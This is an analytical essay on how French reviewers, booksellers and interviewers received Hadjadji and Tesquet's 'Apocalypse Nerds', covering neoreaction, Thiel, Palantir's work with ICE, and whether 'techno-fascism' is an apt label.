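# The French reception of "Apocalypse Nerds" by Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet

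## What the book argued when it appeared in September 2025

*Apocalypse Nerds. Comment les techno-fascistes ont pris le pouvoir* ("How the techno-fascists took power") is a political essay by the French journalists Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet. The Paris publisher Éditions Divergences released it in September 2025. Hadjadji and Tesquet argue that part of Silicon Valley's elite has joined Donald Trump's second administration in an anti-democratic project, and that this project deserves its own name, techno-fascism.

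Tesquet works in the investigations unit of the weekly magazine Télérama and has written for years about surveillance technology. Hadjadji covers the political economy of the digital industry. Her earlier book with Divergences, *No Crypto*, dealt with cryptocurrency, and through it she first came across several of the investors who feature in the new book.

Hadjadji and Tesquet were writing about very recent events. In *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme*, Durand Folco (2026) lists Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Elon Musk among the guests at Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025. Musk then ran the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) until May, seeking hundreds of billions of dollars in federal cuts, partly with AI. The Spectre podcast episode *Le techno-fascisme, stade suprême du capitalisme ?*, which had Hadjadji and Tesquet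 as guests, adds that the cuts spared the repressive arms of the state, which fits their thesis well.

Hadjadji and Tesquet offered a definition and a history of "techno-fascism". They did not coin the word. The New Yorker had run a piece called "Techno-Fascism Comes to America" in February 2025. In its announcement of a reading in Montreuil, *Discussion autour du livre "Apocalypse Nerds"* (2025), Café-Librairie Michèle Firk thanks them for attempting a theory of a term that people often use but rarely define.

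### From libertarianism to techno-fascism

Hadjadji and Tesquet (2026) said in *L'avenir du technofascisme*, an interview with the review La Grande Conversation, that they had wanted to put an end to the picture of Silicon Valley as a uniformly progressive place. They said the picture had lasted because Google worked closely with the Obama administration, employees in the Bay Area voted Democratic, and Republican politicians kept complaining that progressive platforms censored them. All of this hid what the industry's leaders believed.

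The book takes some of its older evidence from Hadjadji's work on cryptocurrency. She describes the Californian computing counterculture that began in the late 1960s as permissive about drugs and morals but radically hostile to economic regulation, and says its members read the novelist Ayn Rand and the Austrian free-market economists. The authors also draw openly on Sylvie Laurent's short book *La Contre-révolution californienne*, which traces the links between the industry and thinkers who defended racial and sexual hierarchies. Laurent's argument, as it appeared in Contretemps, is that anyone who explains the present turn as a betrayal of founding ideals unknowingly keeps the founding legend alive.

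This argument is convincing, but it shows only that reactionaries were in Silicon Valley all along, not how many there were or how much they mattered. Regnauld (2026), who cites the book in *La sommation technologique*, is careful not to treat the industry as an ideological bloc and describes the reactionary current as one tendency among others.

The book then turns to American libertarianism. French readers tend to know it only as a defence of markets and personal freedom, the authors said in the interview, because France has no organised libertarian tradition. A libertarian in this sense would let people buy drugs, carry guns or sell sex. But the movement was politically marginal, and in the 1980s and 1990s it sought allies among the paleoconservatives, who stood to the right of the Republican Party and wanted a return to traditional values. That alliance produced paleolibertarianism, which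 keeps the belief that markets produce order spontaneously and adds a social conservatism that takes hierarchy among human beings for granted.

Their main example is the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe. In *Democracy: The God That Failed*, published in the early 2000s, Hoppe argued for a return to monarchical rule. He also held that a libertarian order would have to physically remove people with "alternative" ways of life, who the authors say include environmentalists, communists and homosexuals. This wing of the movement left Washington's think tanks and settled in the South, around the Mises Institute in Alabama.

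*Apocalypse Nerds* moves fastest when it explains how paleolibertarianism got from Alabama to California. It argues that libertarianism was already the dominant political outlook of the tech elite, so once the paleolibertarians became the centre of gravity of libertarianism, they "almost mechanically" became that of the tech elite too. That does not follow, because a founder who got his libertarianism from Ayn Rand's novels might never have noticed what an institute in Alabama was doing. The book has to show who carried the ideas across, and it has one good candidate in Curtis Yarvin.

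Yarvin is a programmer who began blogging in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug and became the central writer of neoreaction, an online current that rejects democracy. He holds that universities and the press form a "Cathedral" that manufactures egalitarian opinion, and that a competent king should run the state as a chief executive runs a company. The British philosopher Nick Land extended these ideas in a 2012 essay, *The Dark Enlightenment*, which gave neoreaction its other name. Yarvin still argues for monarchy, saying "We needed a monarch" of the period after the pandemic in Le Grand Continent's *Curtis Yarvin* (2025).

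*Apocalypse Nerds* presents Hoppe as a guiding figure for Yarvin. Durand Folco notes that the investor Peter Thiel funded Yarvin, and that Vice President J. D. Vance, whom Thiel also backed, acknowledged Yarvin's influence on his thinking in 2024. Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. La Vie des idées (2026), reviewing a book by Miranda on neoreaction, counts Thiel and the investor Marc Andreessen among the people who produce neoreactionary ideas as well as promote them. Hoppe's ideas are therefore connected to the White House, but through a handful of people, and "mechanically" is too strong a word for that connection.

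Neoreaction also has a territorial programme. Yarvin imagined a "patchwork" of small city-states, each run as a company, whose residents would be customers and could leave if they disliked the service. In 2022 the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan used the name Network State for a related project to found new, privately governed communities that would compete with nation states. The book describes what such places would sell as "sovereignty-as-a-service", detached from "all territorial or popular legitimacy", in words quoted by Café-Librairie Michèle Firk. One of the attempts it describes selects its citizens partly on an "aesthetic" criterion. Asked about this in the interview, Hadjadji and Tesquet called it a form of racism and said that capital is the criterion that really matters.

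The existing cases are more modest than the theory. Durand Folco cites Starbase, a Texas village of about 300 people, most of whom work for Musk's company SpaceX. Residents voted in May 2025 to make it a municipality, which gives SpaceX great influence over local planning rules. Starbase is still subject to Texas law, and it resembles an old company town much more than a rival of the United States.

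In the interview, Hadjadji and Tesquet define techno-fascism as the meeting of an authoritarian libertarianism with a use of power that is becoming fascist. The libertarianism comes from the tech elite and the power from the second Trump administration. Neither is enough alone, since a blogger like Yarvin has no state power without a president.

The Montreuil summary, written within weeks of publication, shifts the emphasis of the book's definition. It describes techno-fascism as a set of techniques of government much more than a unified doctrine, with adherents who hold that power is now digital and infrastructural. The two versions are compatible, but they differ in how long techno-fascism could last. An alliance between the tech elite and the president ends if they fall out, while a way of governing through private software could outlive the alliance and even the administration, since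 the next government would inherit the contracts.

### The title, and how to hollow out a state

The "apocalypse" in the title comes from Thiel. He published a short essay in the Financial Times, "A time for truth and reconciliation", on 10 January 2025, according to The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel's Apocalypse Dreams*. The New Republic's *Peter Thiel's Twisted Vision for the Trump Presidency* points out that the headline alludes to South Africa's commission on the crimes of apartheid. Thiel recalled that Barack Obama had told his staff in 2016 that Trump's victory was "not the apocalypse". The newsletter Unpopular Front quotes the essay's reference to the word's original Greek sense of "unveiling". In that sense, Thiel thought, nobody could offer the same comfort in 2025. Trump's return announced "the apokálypsis of the ancien regime's secrets".

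Hadjadji and Tesquet read a programme into this. They said Thiel wants to supply the instruments of revelation, an idea they connect with Palantir, the data-analysis company he co-founded, which is named after the seeing stones in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. In their account, the revelation would then open the way to another, anti-democratic order, whose beginnings he is already financing. In his lines on *apokálypsis*, Thiel promises only disclosure, with truth first and reconciliation after. Hadjadji and Tesquet infer the new order from his investments, which may well be the better guide to what he wants.

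The title also alludes, more lightly, to Francis Ford Coppola's film *Apocalypse Now*, and the authors call their entrepreneurs, financiers and ideologues horsemen of the apocalypse. In the interview they also gave the word an economic meaning. They described apocalypse as the stretch between time and its end, and placed venture capital in that stretch. In their account, an investor backs a hundred ideas, expects ninety-nine to fail, and hopes that the last one brings a fortune and perhaps saves mankind.

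Hadjadji and Tesquet said in the interview that one hollows out a state rather than overthrowing it in a coup. The idea was already in circulation when the book appeared. The Montreuil summary describes techno-fascists who offer to empty the state of its substance and replace it with algorithms and chatbots. The programme note for a late-September talk, Bains des Pâquis' *How technofascists took power* (2025), describes a state that "reprograms itself like a start-up".

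Palantir is the authors' best illustration of how this might work, and they discussed it at length in the interview. Police forces and intelligence agencies hand their analysis to the company, which makes sense of data they already hold, and over time they become unable to do without it. By the authors' account, when the New York police fell out with Palantir, the company could let the contract go because it would take its methods with it and leave the police with data they could no longer use. The authors see the same dependence growing at ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, where software now helps to pick out targets. They expect the resulting state to keep its army and police, automated and partly private, and to drop redistribution.

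Any large software supplier creates some dependence of this kind, and governments have complained about it for decades. "Apocalypse Nerds" argues that Palantir is different because it takes over the government's role of deciding who counts as a threat. A reader could test that claim contract by contract.

It also fits poorly with the subtitle. The past tense of "took power" implies a finished event, while hollowing out is slow and can stop halfway. The Montreuil summary quotes a more cautious line: "Our nightmares are still only their dreams, but this world is in germ."

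### Behemoth

A reader might object that the people around Trump do not agree on anything. His base is nationalist, isolationist and often devoutly Christian, while the tech elite hopes to overcome death through machines. Hadjadji and Tesquet take their answer from Franz Neumann, a German jurist who fled the Nazis and published *Behemoth*, a study of the regime, in 1942.

Neumann argued that the Third Reich looked like a monolith but was made up of rival factions and bureaucracies that constantly fought one another. As Hadjadji and Tesquet summarise him, the regime drew its strength from organising and exploiting these conflicts, and the Führer's job was to make the factions coexist. They see the same pattern around Trump, who has no coherent ideology but an exceptional capacity to produce political energy. Yarvin speaks of channelling Trump's "monarchical energy", and Hadjadji and Tesquet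 compare the president to a mineral deposit that others hope to mine. Vance is the go-between for the tech elite and the base.

On this account, the factions share a list of enemies, namely democratic institutions, international law, multilateralism, and positive law (law that people make and can change, as opposed to a natural order). Durand Folco, who uses the same word for the same coalition, disagrees. He thinks such an alliance cannot exist without a common political vision or a shared story, and he attributes two complementary ideologies to it, paleoconservatism for Trump and the populists and neoreaction for Silicon Valley. If the allies share only enemies, their coalition should start to break up once it has beaten them, whereas a common vision would give them something to build afterwards.

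Jean-Louis Missika, one of the two interviewers, made a shorter objection when Hadjadji and Tesquet explained Neumann, saying that this is true of all power. He has a point, since every governing coalition contains rivals and most leaders play them off against each other. The comparison also makes the thesis rather hard to refute, because a public quarrel between nationalists and tech billionaires counts as evidence of the Behemoth, and a truce would too. But it does answer the easy objection that a movement so divided cannot be dangerous, since the Nazi regime Neumann described was also divided.

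### Two centuries of counter-Enlightenment

The longest intellectual lineage the book traces goes back to the French Revolution and its enemies, above all Joseph de Maistre, the Savoyard writer who defended the monarchy and the Church against the revolutionaries. The programme note from Bains des Pâquis describes today's conflict as a repeat of the old one between Enlightenment and Anti-Enlightenment. Here the book draws on the historian Zeev Sternhell, among others, who described the Anti-Enlightenment as a continuous tradition.

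Henri Verdier, the other interviewer, asked Hadjadji and Tesquet whether they really believed that a tradition had been handed down for two centuries, or said so for the intellectual beauty of it. They answered that these people sincerely oppose the Enlightenment. They said that Thiel cites almost only Europeans, and the most counter-revolutionary ones, including Carl Schmitt, the German jurist for whom politics begins with naming an enemy, and that Yarvin openly claims the inheritance. Maistre and Edmund Burke, they added, are now shared references in Budapest, Washington and Paris.

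Hadjadji and Tesquet also argued that European counter-revolutionary thought had crossed the Atlantic, mixed with other influences there, and was now returning to Europe as an import, much as "French Theory" once travelled the other way. One of their examples is the "great replacement", the French writer Renaud Camus's theory that immigrants are supplanting native Europeans, which has admirers in American intellectual circles. When Yarvin came to Paris, they said, he met only Camus and the far-right politician Éric Zemmour. They added that nothing is reproduced exactly along the way.

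This shows that Thiel and Yarvin have taken up old books and mean what they say about them, which answers a slightly different question from Verdier's. A tradition handed down over two hundred years would need intermediaries in each generation, and in their reply the authors name very few between Maistre and the internet. Land is also hard to fit into a straight line of descent, because Durand Folco traces his early thought to Marx, Georges Bataille and Gilles Deleuze, which puts French Theory among the sources of the Dark Enlightenment. The authors concede something similar about Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023, which they call more a collage than a synthesis. It thanks an Italian futurist, Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek, Ada Lovelace and Andy Warhol.

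## Reviews and interviews, September 2025 to January 2026

Hadjadji and Tesquet began presenting the book in the month it came out, and several of their first hosts already shared their worries. On 4 September 2025 they recorded an episode of Trench Tech, a podcast that campaigns for ethical technology. Its hosts, Cyrille Chaudoit and Mick Levy, presented techno-fascism as an established fact. According to the introduction, the word "is no longer a hypothesis" because the phenomenon is taking shape in the United States and has begun to spread. The episode covered the ideologues, immigration policy, private surveillance, the export of these methods to Europe, warning signs to watch for, and ways for governments and citizens to respond.

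Their introduction goes further than the book in describing Trump's second term, the tech elite's wish to speed up technological change at any cost, and the power of technology as one "coherent project". That description is hard to reconcile with the *Behemoth* comparison, which presents a quarrelling coalition, and it would lead a listener who knew only the introduction to expect the book to reveal a plan.

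Ugo Palheta presents "Minuit dans le siècle" ("Midnight in the Century"), a fortnightly programme about fascism and the movements that oppose it, on Spectre, an activist podcast platform funded entirely by donations. He hosted Hadjadji and Tesquet on episode 60, after the book's publication, and called *Apocalypse Nerds* an "important book". The episode's title, a question about whether techno-fascism is the highest stage of capitalism, alludes to Lenin's pamphlet on imperialism.

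Palheta wanted to understand the techno-fascists as a set of ideas, a fraction of the bourgeoisie and a symptom of changes in capitalism. The genealogy from Maistre to Yarvin helps explain only the ideas. Showing that the tech elite acts as a fraction of a class requires looking at how its companies make money and why they came to need the state. Hadjadji and Tesquet include such material, especially on defence contracts, and Palheta's approach gives more weight to it than to the old books Thiel likes to quote.

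### Talks and early objections

On the morning of 28 September, Hadjadji and Tesquet spoke at the Bains des Pâquis, public baths in Geneva that hold philosophy talks. The organisers praised a "hard-hitting essay" that combines investigation with philosophy. They also listed Musk, Thiel, Vance and Yarvin as "visionary billionaires", but Vance is a politician and Yarvin a blogger. The error matters because the book gives these men quite different roles.

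The booksellers at Café-Librairie Michèle Firk in Montreuil, just east of Paris, wrote something close to a review for their evening with Hadjadji and Tesquet on 8 October. They had liked Hadjadji's *No Crypto*, and they saw the "shadow" of the historian Quinn Slobodian over the new book. Slobodian's *Le Capitalisme de l'apocalypse* describes how radical defenders of the market use free zones, tax havens and city-states to escape democracy, so his influence is clearest where Hadjadji and Tesquet discuss the Network State. The booksellers did not treat this influence as a fault. They were also pleased to find other familiar names, including the American essayist John Ganz and the philosophers Giorgio Agamben and Jacques Rancière.

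They added a comparison with the White House's plans for Gaza, which then included a free zone and a board of technocrats chaired by Trump. The comparison extends "sovereignty-as-a-service" from start-up manifestos to government policy. It fits the lack of popular legitimacy well but is otherwise poor, because residents of Yarvin's city-states could at least leave, an option nobody was offering the people of Gaza.

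The booksellers were less careful about who counts as a techno-fascist. Their list includes Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written at length about the danger that advanced AI could destroy humanity. They admit that neoreactionaries differ from "longtermists", who give great moral weight to future generations, and from "effective accelerationists", who want to build technology as fast as possible. But they insist that the groups share a political core of eugenics, elitism and the belief that a high IQ entitles people to shape the future. As evidence they mention Thiel's fondness for Tolkien and Yarvin's idea of a monarch who rules like a chief executive, but they give no evidence for Bostrom or Altman.

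The booksellers use the historian Jeffrey Herf's idea of "reactionary modernism" to explain how such people can love machines and hate democracy. Herf applied the term to German thinkers before and during Nazism who embraced modern technology while rejecting the Enlightenment. Regnauld also cites Herf's study in his 2026 introduction. The idea gives Hadjadji and Tesquet a precedent for a combination that many readers would otherwise find absurd.

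Some October responses were more critical. On 11 October the blog Points d'ancrage published *Au-delà de Thiel & Musk, comprendre le techno-fascisme comme processus structurel* (2025), which discusses *Apocalypse Nerds* together with Thibault Prévost's *Les Prophètes de l'IA*. The blogger feared that books about the worst people in Silicon Valley end up explaining digital capitalism through those people's personalities. A week later the philosopher Éric Sadin, in an interview with Libération (2025), called the fashionable notion of techno-fascism simplistic.

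Sadin was discussing the label and also had his own book on generative AI to present, *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*. He has criticised the digital industry for about ten years, and is alarmed that machines now produce language. He told Libération that chatbots will learn which words affect each of us from the way we write, and will use that influence mainly to make us buy things. This danger would exist under any president, and even if all the ideologues in *Apocalypse Nerds* were gone.

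### Two sympathetic interviewers

On 19 January 2026, La Grande Conversation, the review of the centre-left think tank Terra Nova, published a long interview with Hadjadji and Tesquet. The interviewers were Jean-Louis Missika, a sociologist of the media and former deputy mayor of Paris, and Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs until 2025. In *Le Business de la haine* (2022), their book on the internet, democracy and social media, they had proposed calling the big platforms "private political institutions", so they already agreed with much of the thesis of *Apocalypse Nerds*.

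Verdier began by praising the work of tracing the ideas behind Trumpism. The two interviewers also pushed back, asking about the word "fascism", whether tech bosses might be mere opportunists, and about the two pages the book spends on remedies. They challenged the claims about current events less, and Verdier sometimes made stronger ones than his guests did. At one point he said that the United States was really preparing for a war with China on the Moon within five years and that Palantir had won the contract for "command and control", and nobody asked him how he knew this.

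Verdier first asked whether the authors had been surprised when the United States bombed Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Tesquet said that nobody could have foreseen the spectacle of Maduro being displayed as a prize of war, but that the policy behind it had been public for months. He cited Stephen Miller, Trump's deputy chief of staff, who had justified the operation by calling force the iron law of international relations.

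Hadjadji said that Venezuela and a possible annexation of Greenland were opportunities for the entrepreneurs and financiers described in the book. She said they could take land, oil and rare minerals, use them for data centres and mining, and found "Freedom Cities" under private rule. She saw this as the Network State in practice.

Tesquet's reading is safer. American presidents had intervened in Latin America for more than a century before anyone proposed the Network State, and oil is a sufficient motive. The capture of Maduro could have given investors an opening, as Hadjadji said, but this doesn't show that they had any part in the decision. Neither interviewer asked her to name an investor or a project.

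### Europe as the adversary

Verdier was more struck by the US National Security Strategy, dated November 2025. Admitting to a little exaggeration, he said that it presents Europe's intellectual and moral decadence as a greater worry than China and Russia, and calls for American diplomats to support nationalist parties across the European Union. The strategy is broader than his summary, putting the Western Hemisphere ahead of the other regions and dealing at length with deterring a war over Taiwan. But it is indeed hostile to Europe's present governments, and Verdier, who had spent years as a diplomat, said that he had not seen this coming.

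Tesquet argued that the strategy treats Europe as an ideological adversary because Europe is still the home of liberal democracy. He called the text the written version of Vance's February 2025 speech in Munich, and said it used the language of Europe's own identitarian right almost word for word.

Tesquet also described a far-right conference he had recently attended in Brussels, Battle for the Soul of Europe, organised by the Belgian branch of a think tank that receives Hungarian government money. He said the people there were anxious about decline but wanted to stay in the EU and undermine it from within, the same method the book describes. This is some of the better evidence in the interview because Tesquet saw it himself. But if European nationalists have come to the same method, hollowing out institutions is not unique to technologists.

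The American strategy supports sovereign nations, while the Network State would make nations obsolete, which makes it difficult to group all this under techno-fascism. Tesquet answered that two other factions, the national-conservatives and the post-liberals, currently set the agenda in Washington, and that both reject liberal democracy. He regards their talk of a return to nation states as an intermediate stage. In his view, once the EU had broken up, its members would compete with one another on tax, regulation and security, and eventually with private entities selling the same services. Hadjadji agreed, and added that libertarians expect competition to eliminate the weaker forms of government.

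Hadjadji and Tesquet can therefore count a nationalist policy as a step towards the end of nations. That forecast may prove right, but the national-conservatives would have good reason to stop at the nationalist stage, which is the one they like.

Missika suggested more simply that Washington wants vassals, and that a state of 50 million people is easier to dominate than a union of 450 million. Hadjadji offered a practical motive, the EU's regulation of online platforms. Its Digital Services Act had allowed some action against Musk's network X, and in December Musk called for the abolition of the EU. She thought the AI Act, by contrast, had become almost harmless.

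This kind of self-interest would explain much of the hostility without any counter-revolution. But Missika saw that it doesn't explain why the Trump administration treats authoritarian powers, including a much bigger rival than Europe, as trading partners and reserves its moral condemnation for democracies. Hadjadji and Tesquet replied that it condemns them because they are democracies, and their explanation is better than his on this point.

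### Palantir as a theory of the state

Tesquet was most specific about techno-fascism when he discussed Palantir. He said the company originated after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when its founders thought that American intelligence had failed and that a private company could do better. He then recalled a Reddit exchange in which someone asked Thiel whether Palantir was a subsidiary of the CIA, whose investment fund, In-Q-Tel, had helped finance the company at the start. Thiel replied that the CIA was a subsidiary of Palantir. Tesquet took the joke as expressing a sincere belief that the company is larger than the state and contains it.

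Tesquet then argued that Palantir aims to "devour" the core functions of government, and he summed up his view as "Palantir is a theory of the state." He said its founders see it as more than a contractor and believe it embodies what the state should become, largely automated and not slowed by debate. He connected this with Schmitt's idea that the sovereign designates the enemy, and said Palantir's software does this constantly, whether it picks out Palestinians or foreigners on American soil.

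Tesquet's main example was the immigration agency ICE. He called its partnership with Palantir the very model of a techno-fascist architecture, in which the armed side of the punitive state is largely private and an algorithmic system selects targets, identifies threats and makes the operational decisions. He added that Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, now supports Trump's harsher immigration policy. Tesquet thinks Karp was always a bad cop like Thiel, although he had long passed for the Democrat of the pair and the good cop.

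Software that ranks names strongly influences whom ICE agents go after, so Tesquet is right to worry about who writes it. "Largely private" is an exaggeration, though, because the agents work for the federal government. The parallel with Schmitt has a bigger problem, because Trump had publicly named immigrants as the enemy and won an election on it before Palantir's software helped to find them. If the sovereign is whoever names the enemy, the sovereign here is still the president. Tesquet would have a stronger example if the software had produced a category of suspects that no politician had asked for.

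Tesquet also saw in the name of a Palantir product, Ontology, an ambition to rewrite the world in a proprietary language. In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists, but programmers have for decades used the word for any formal list of the kinds of things in a database and the relations between them, so the name is very weak evidence of such an ambition. The concern that a police force might come to see its city through a supplier's categories is serious, but it doesn't depend on the product's name.

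Verdier did not question any of this, and agreed that companies of this kind leave storing data to others and "make the brain". Hadjadji pointed to a more systematic source, the website *The Authoritarian Stack* by the Italian researcher Francesca Bria. It covers how companies are making themselves part of public policy, starting with security and defence. Hadjadji said one could just as well call it the techno-fascist stack.

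### What might come to France

Tesquet said that Latin America had become Washington's backyard again, with Venezuela only the latest example, and that the Americans were announcing the same treatment for Europe. Missika wondered whether France was simply a little behind. Tesquet thought France had already begun to import American methods, and he named Sarah Knafo, a member of the European Parliament for Zemmour's party Reconquête. He found her imitation so crude that he called it almost "cosplay".

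Tesquet said such politicians had lacked money, allies and credibility abroad, but that this was changing. Musk had publicly backed Alice Weidel of the German far-right party AfD, and American officials had commented on the trial of Marine Le Pen. He expected more campaigns of this kind, which would present French far-right figures as natural and modern choices.

Hadjadji then named French law as an obstacle, because it does not allow unlimited political donations. In the United States, she said, money buys power, and the hundreds of millions of dollars given by the tech industry, above all by cryptocurrency companies, were decisive in Trump's re-election. Tesquet illustrated the difference with Pierre-Édouard Stérin, a conservative billionaire who likes to see himself as a French Peter Thiel. Thiel could spend millions of dollars backing Vance and help turn a successful author into a senator.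 Stérin has to work on the margins of elections, so through his project Périclès he funds training, networks and influence in culture and the media. Tesquet thought that this slows him down but does not stop him.

Verdier counted three locks: the rules on campaign finance, the regulation of political advertising and the EU's data protection law. He had visited Michael Bloomberg's campaign headquarters during the 2020 Democratic primaries and found 54 tables, one for each state and four for groups such as women and Latinos. At each table, three data scientists and a spin doctor wrote a dozen targeted messages a day, using more than 200 pieces of information on every American voter. Verdier was impressed that a campaign with everything against it still took 18% of the vote on the main day of the primaries. But Bloomberg lost badly, which counts against the idea that money simply buys power.

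The French limits on financing candidates also leave a gap, which Missika had just pointed to when he described the news channel CNews as an imitation of Fox News. A rich man who is not allowed to finance a candidate can still own a television channel, and a channel that broadcasts daily for years could well bring more influence than one large donation. Hadjadji's point holds for sudden, American-style purchases of influence, but it hardly addresses the slower kind that Stérin has chosen.

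Tesquet's word "import" may also understate France's own role. He said himself that ideas travel in both directions, and gave Stérin's call for more births "of European stock" as a European source for Silicon Valley's current obsession with birth rates. The Californians have turned that obsession into a technical project of designing children and optimising family lines. Eight months after the interview, the web channel Hors Série broadcast *Un technofascisme à la française* (2026), with Regnauld as its guest. Its presenters put Stérin in a home-grown "techno-reactionary" bloc with the essayists Laurent Alexandre and Olivier Babeau and the promoters of French "digital sovereignty", which many people in France see as the remedy for dependence on companies like Palantir.

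## Is "fascism" the right word?

Henri Verdier told Hadjadji and Tesquet that he sometimes meets people who have not opened *Apocalypse Nerds* because the word "fascism" in the title makes them expect a militant tract. Verdier, who was on their side, added that one has to read them to see that they chose the term for precise reasons.

Hadjadji replied that the French think only a historian may use the category of fascism. That doesn't address the complaint of Verdier's acquaintances, who suspected that the book would preach at them. They were partly right, since it ends with a call to action and Hadjadji spent the last part of the interview on what the left should do about technology, but this doesn't make the analysis false. Hadjadji and Tesquet said, however, that Fred Turner, an American historian of the Californian counterculture, was glad to hear Europeans talk of techno-fascism, because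 a European voice on the subject carries weight in the United States.

### A process that can restart

Hadjadji also objected to the idea that fascism is confined to the twentieth century. She relies on theories that treat it as a process as well as a regime, and she argued that the right circumstances can restart this process in "hybrid, mutant" forms. She calls the process fascisation. Its forms include techno-fascism and "carbo-fascism", the drive to extract all available oil and gas, whatever the damage, and trust technology to deal with the consequences. Tesquet agreed that leaving fascism to historians would turn it into an inert object, but he thought it healthy for people to argue about the notion, because so much depends on how they use it.

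Historians are less protective of the word than Hadjadji suggested. Enzo Traverso is an Italian historian who taught in France for many years and now works at Cornell University. According to Reichardt, he told a conference of leading scholars in Rome in January 2025 that fascism studies could no longer treat its subject as merely historical. Traverso (2026) repeats this point in *Fascism* but finds the word "clearly inadequate" to describe Trump, Javier Milei, Giorgia Meloni, Viktor Orbán or Marine Le Pen. Since he accepts Hadjadji's premise but still doubts that the word fits, she needs a further argument about the American case.

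Robert Paxton, the American historian who changed how the French see the Vichy regime, has moved closer to Hadjadji's view. He used to think the label overused and wrong for Trump, but Zerofsky (2024) describes in *Donald Trump est-il fasciste ?* how he changed his mind. Paxton also has a more exact account of fascism as a process, with five stages in which a movement forms, takes root in the party system, gains power, exercises it, and finally either radicalises or decays. Anyone who uses this scheme has to say which stage a country has reached, and can turn out to be wrong. Hadjadji spoke only of favourable circumstances, which makes it hard to say what would not count as a mutation of fascism.

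She could find better support in the philosopher Alberto Toscano, who defends using the word today in *Contre le fascisme tardif*, published by Contretemps. Toscano refuses to confine fascism to Italy and Germany between the wars. He follows Aimé Césaire and other anticolonial writers, who argued that fascism brought to Europe methods that European powers had long used in their colonies. If they were right, fascism has roots older than Mussolini, and there is less reason to think it ended with him.

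Toscano also warns that liberals can use the word "fascism" to make something their own political order produced look like an exception to it. He cites Israeli liberals who feared that Benjamin Netanyahu's reform of the Supreme Court would let the police drag people from their beds, though this was already happening to Palestinians in the occupied territories. The same could happen with Silicon Valley, since a reader who learns to call Palantir's partnership with ICE techno-fascist may forget that it began under a Democratic president, Barack Obama.

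### Rebirth, enemies and the missing party

Tesquet conceded that nobody in the Trump administration identifies with twentieth-century Nazism or fascism. He based his case on what he calls constants: ways of exercising power, patterns of thought, designated enemies, and a break with democratic modernity. His argument therefore depends on which resemblances one counts.

The constant he stressed most is palingenesis, the historian Roger Griffin's term for the myth that a nation can be reborn through purification. Tesquet finds it both among transhumanists, who want technology to carry people beyond the limits of the body, and on the most reactionary religious right. Hadjadji hears it in Trump's promise to restore America, which comes with a list of enemies from the radical left to Greta Thunberg, Barack Obama and immigrants. The term fits Trump well, because the idea of a decadent nation that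 will rise again once it has dealt with its internal enemies is very close to what Griffin had in mind.

The word "fascism" fits the tech elite less well. Griffin's full definition of fascism is "a palingenetic form of populist ultra-nationalism", and a transhumanist who hopes to upload his mind meets only the first condition, the promise of rebirth. That promise is too common to identify fascists, since Christians and communists have made it too. When Verdier joked that the transhumanists' escape from death would be for a hundred thousand people, Hadjadji agreed that it was for an elite and called the idea "profoundly aristocratic". She is surely right, but that means it doesn't meet Griffin's populist condition.

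The mass party is missing as well. Paxton's definition of fascism includes "a mass-based party of committed nationalist militants", and nobody has found one behind Yarvin. In *Cartographie des cyber-réacs*, Boussac (2026) reviews the political theorist Arnaud Miranda's book on neoreaction. She starts from a speech that Thiel gave on 26 January 2026 at the Institut de France, the home of the French academies. Some of the press called it "technofascist", and she wonders what such labels mean. She also asks whether neoreactionary ideas have taken hold anywhere outside the internet. She recalls the historian Lisa McGirr's work on American conservatives, whose ideas changed politics only after they had become part of people's daily lives, first locally and then nationally. There is no such study of neoreaction yet.

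Trump has a mass following, but it differs from the ones Mussolini and Hitler built. Toscano observes that today's far right succeeds partly because it asks so little of its "followers", a word he borrows from social media. As an example, he mentions the shock when Trump, defending his tariffs, said that American girls should make do with three dolls instead of thirty. The fascists of the 1930s demanded more of their followers. They also promised a "new man" and a national revolution, and Toscano finds neither at the centre of today's far right.

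The tech elite helps Hadjadji and Tesquet's case on this point, because transhumanists want to create a new man. Trump's movement has mass support and nationalism but little interest in remaking human beings, while Silicon Valley has that interest but little mass support or nationalism. Since Hadjadji and Tesquet define techno-fascism as a meeting of two forces, they can reasonably answer that neither has to meet all the criteria for fascism on its own.

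Regnauld opens his book with a passage from Paxton that seems to agree with Hadjadji and Tesquet. Paxton compares a fascist regime to a glue made from a resin and a hardener. The two ingredients are fascist dynamism and conservative order, which stick together because both detest liberalism and will use any means against their common enemies. But only the first ingredient is fascist. The conservatives were the established elites who went along, and Thiel and Musk could well be playing that role, much as German industrialists did in the 1930s. In that case, one could call the regime fascist without calling Thiel and Musk techno-fascists.

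### What kind of state?

The philosopher Éric Sadin dismissed the label in Libération, mainly because of what it implies about the state. Fascism, he said, is a century old and implies authoritarianism and the imposition of a single order. He now sees a coalition of interests: an industry that wants profits, politicians who believe digital innovation is the future of capitalism, companies and public institutions that want to cut costs, and billions of people who enjoy the convenience and distraction. This describes the spread of chatbots well but ICE poorly, because a person whom armed agents arrest in the street is not taking part in such a coalition.

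Sadin's point about the single order is harder to answer. Mussolini wanted everything inside the state and would have had no sympathy for a plan to break states up and let private territories compete with them. Hadjadji replies that the techno-fascists keep the first half of Carl Schmitt's formula, "strong state and healthy economy".

But Schmitt used that formula in a lecture to industrialists in November 1932, some months before he joined the Nazi party. Another jurist, Hermann Heller, soon called the programme "authoritarian liberalism". The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou published the two texts together in 2020, so the term was available to French writers. It fits a state that polices its population and leaves the rest to the market, and it can apply without a mass party or a myth of national rebirth. It fits Trump's nationalism less well, which is probably the best reason to want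 a stronger word.

### The people and the engineers

Tesquet tried to connect the nationalists and the technologists through their ideas of community. The nationalists, he said, now see the nation state as an organic community that arose by itself, rather than as a modern political construction. He traced this idea to the Nazi *Volksgemeinschaft*, the "people's community", which the Nazis presented as natural and homogeneous and put beyond democratic debate. For the founders of new countries, he half-jokingly proposed the term *Grokgemeinschaft*, after Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. Membership would be based on technical optimisation and would not require a shared nation or culture. Tesquet described it as a society of engineers, organised around performance, calculation and selection, "including biological" selection.

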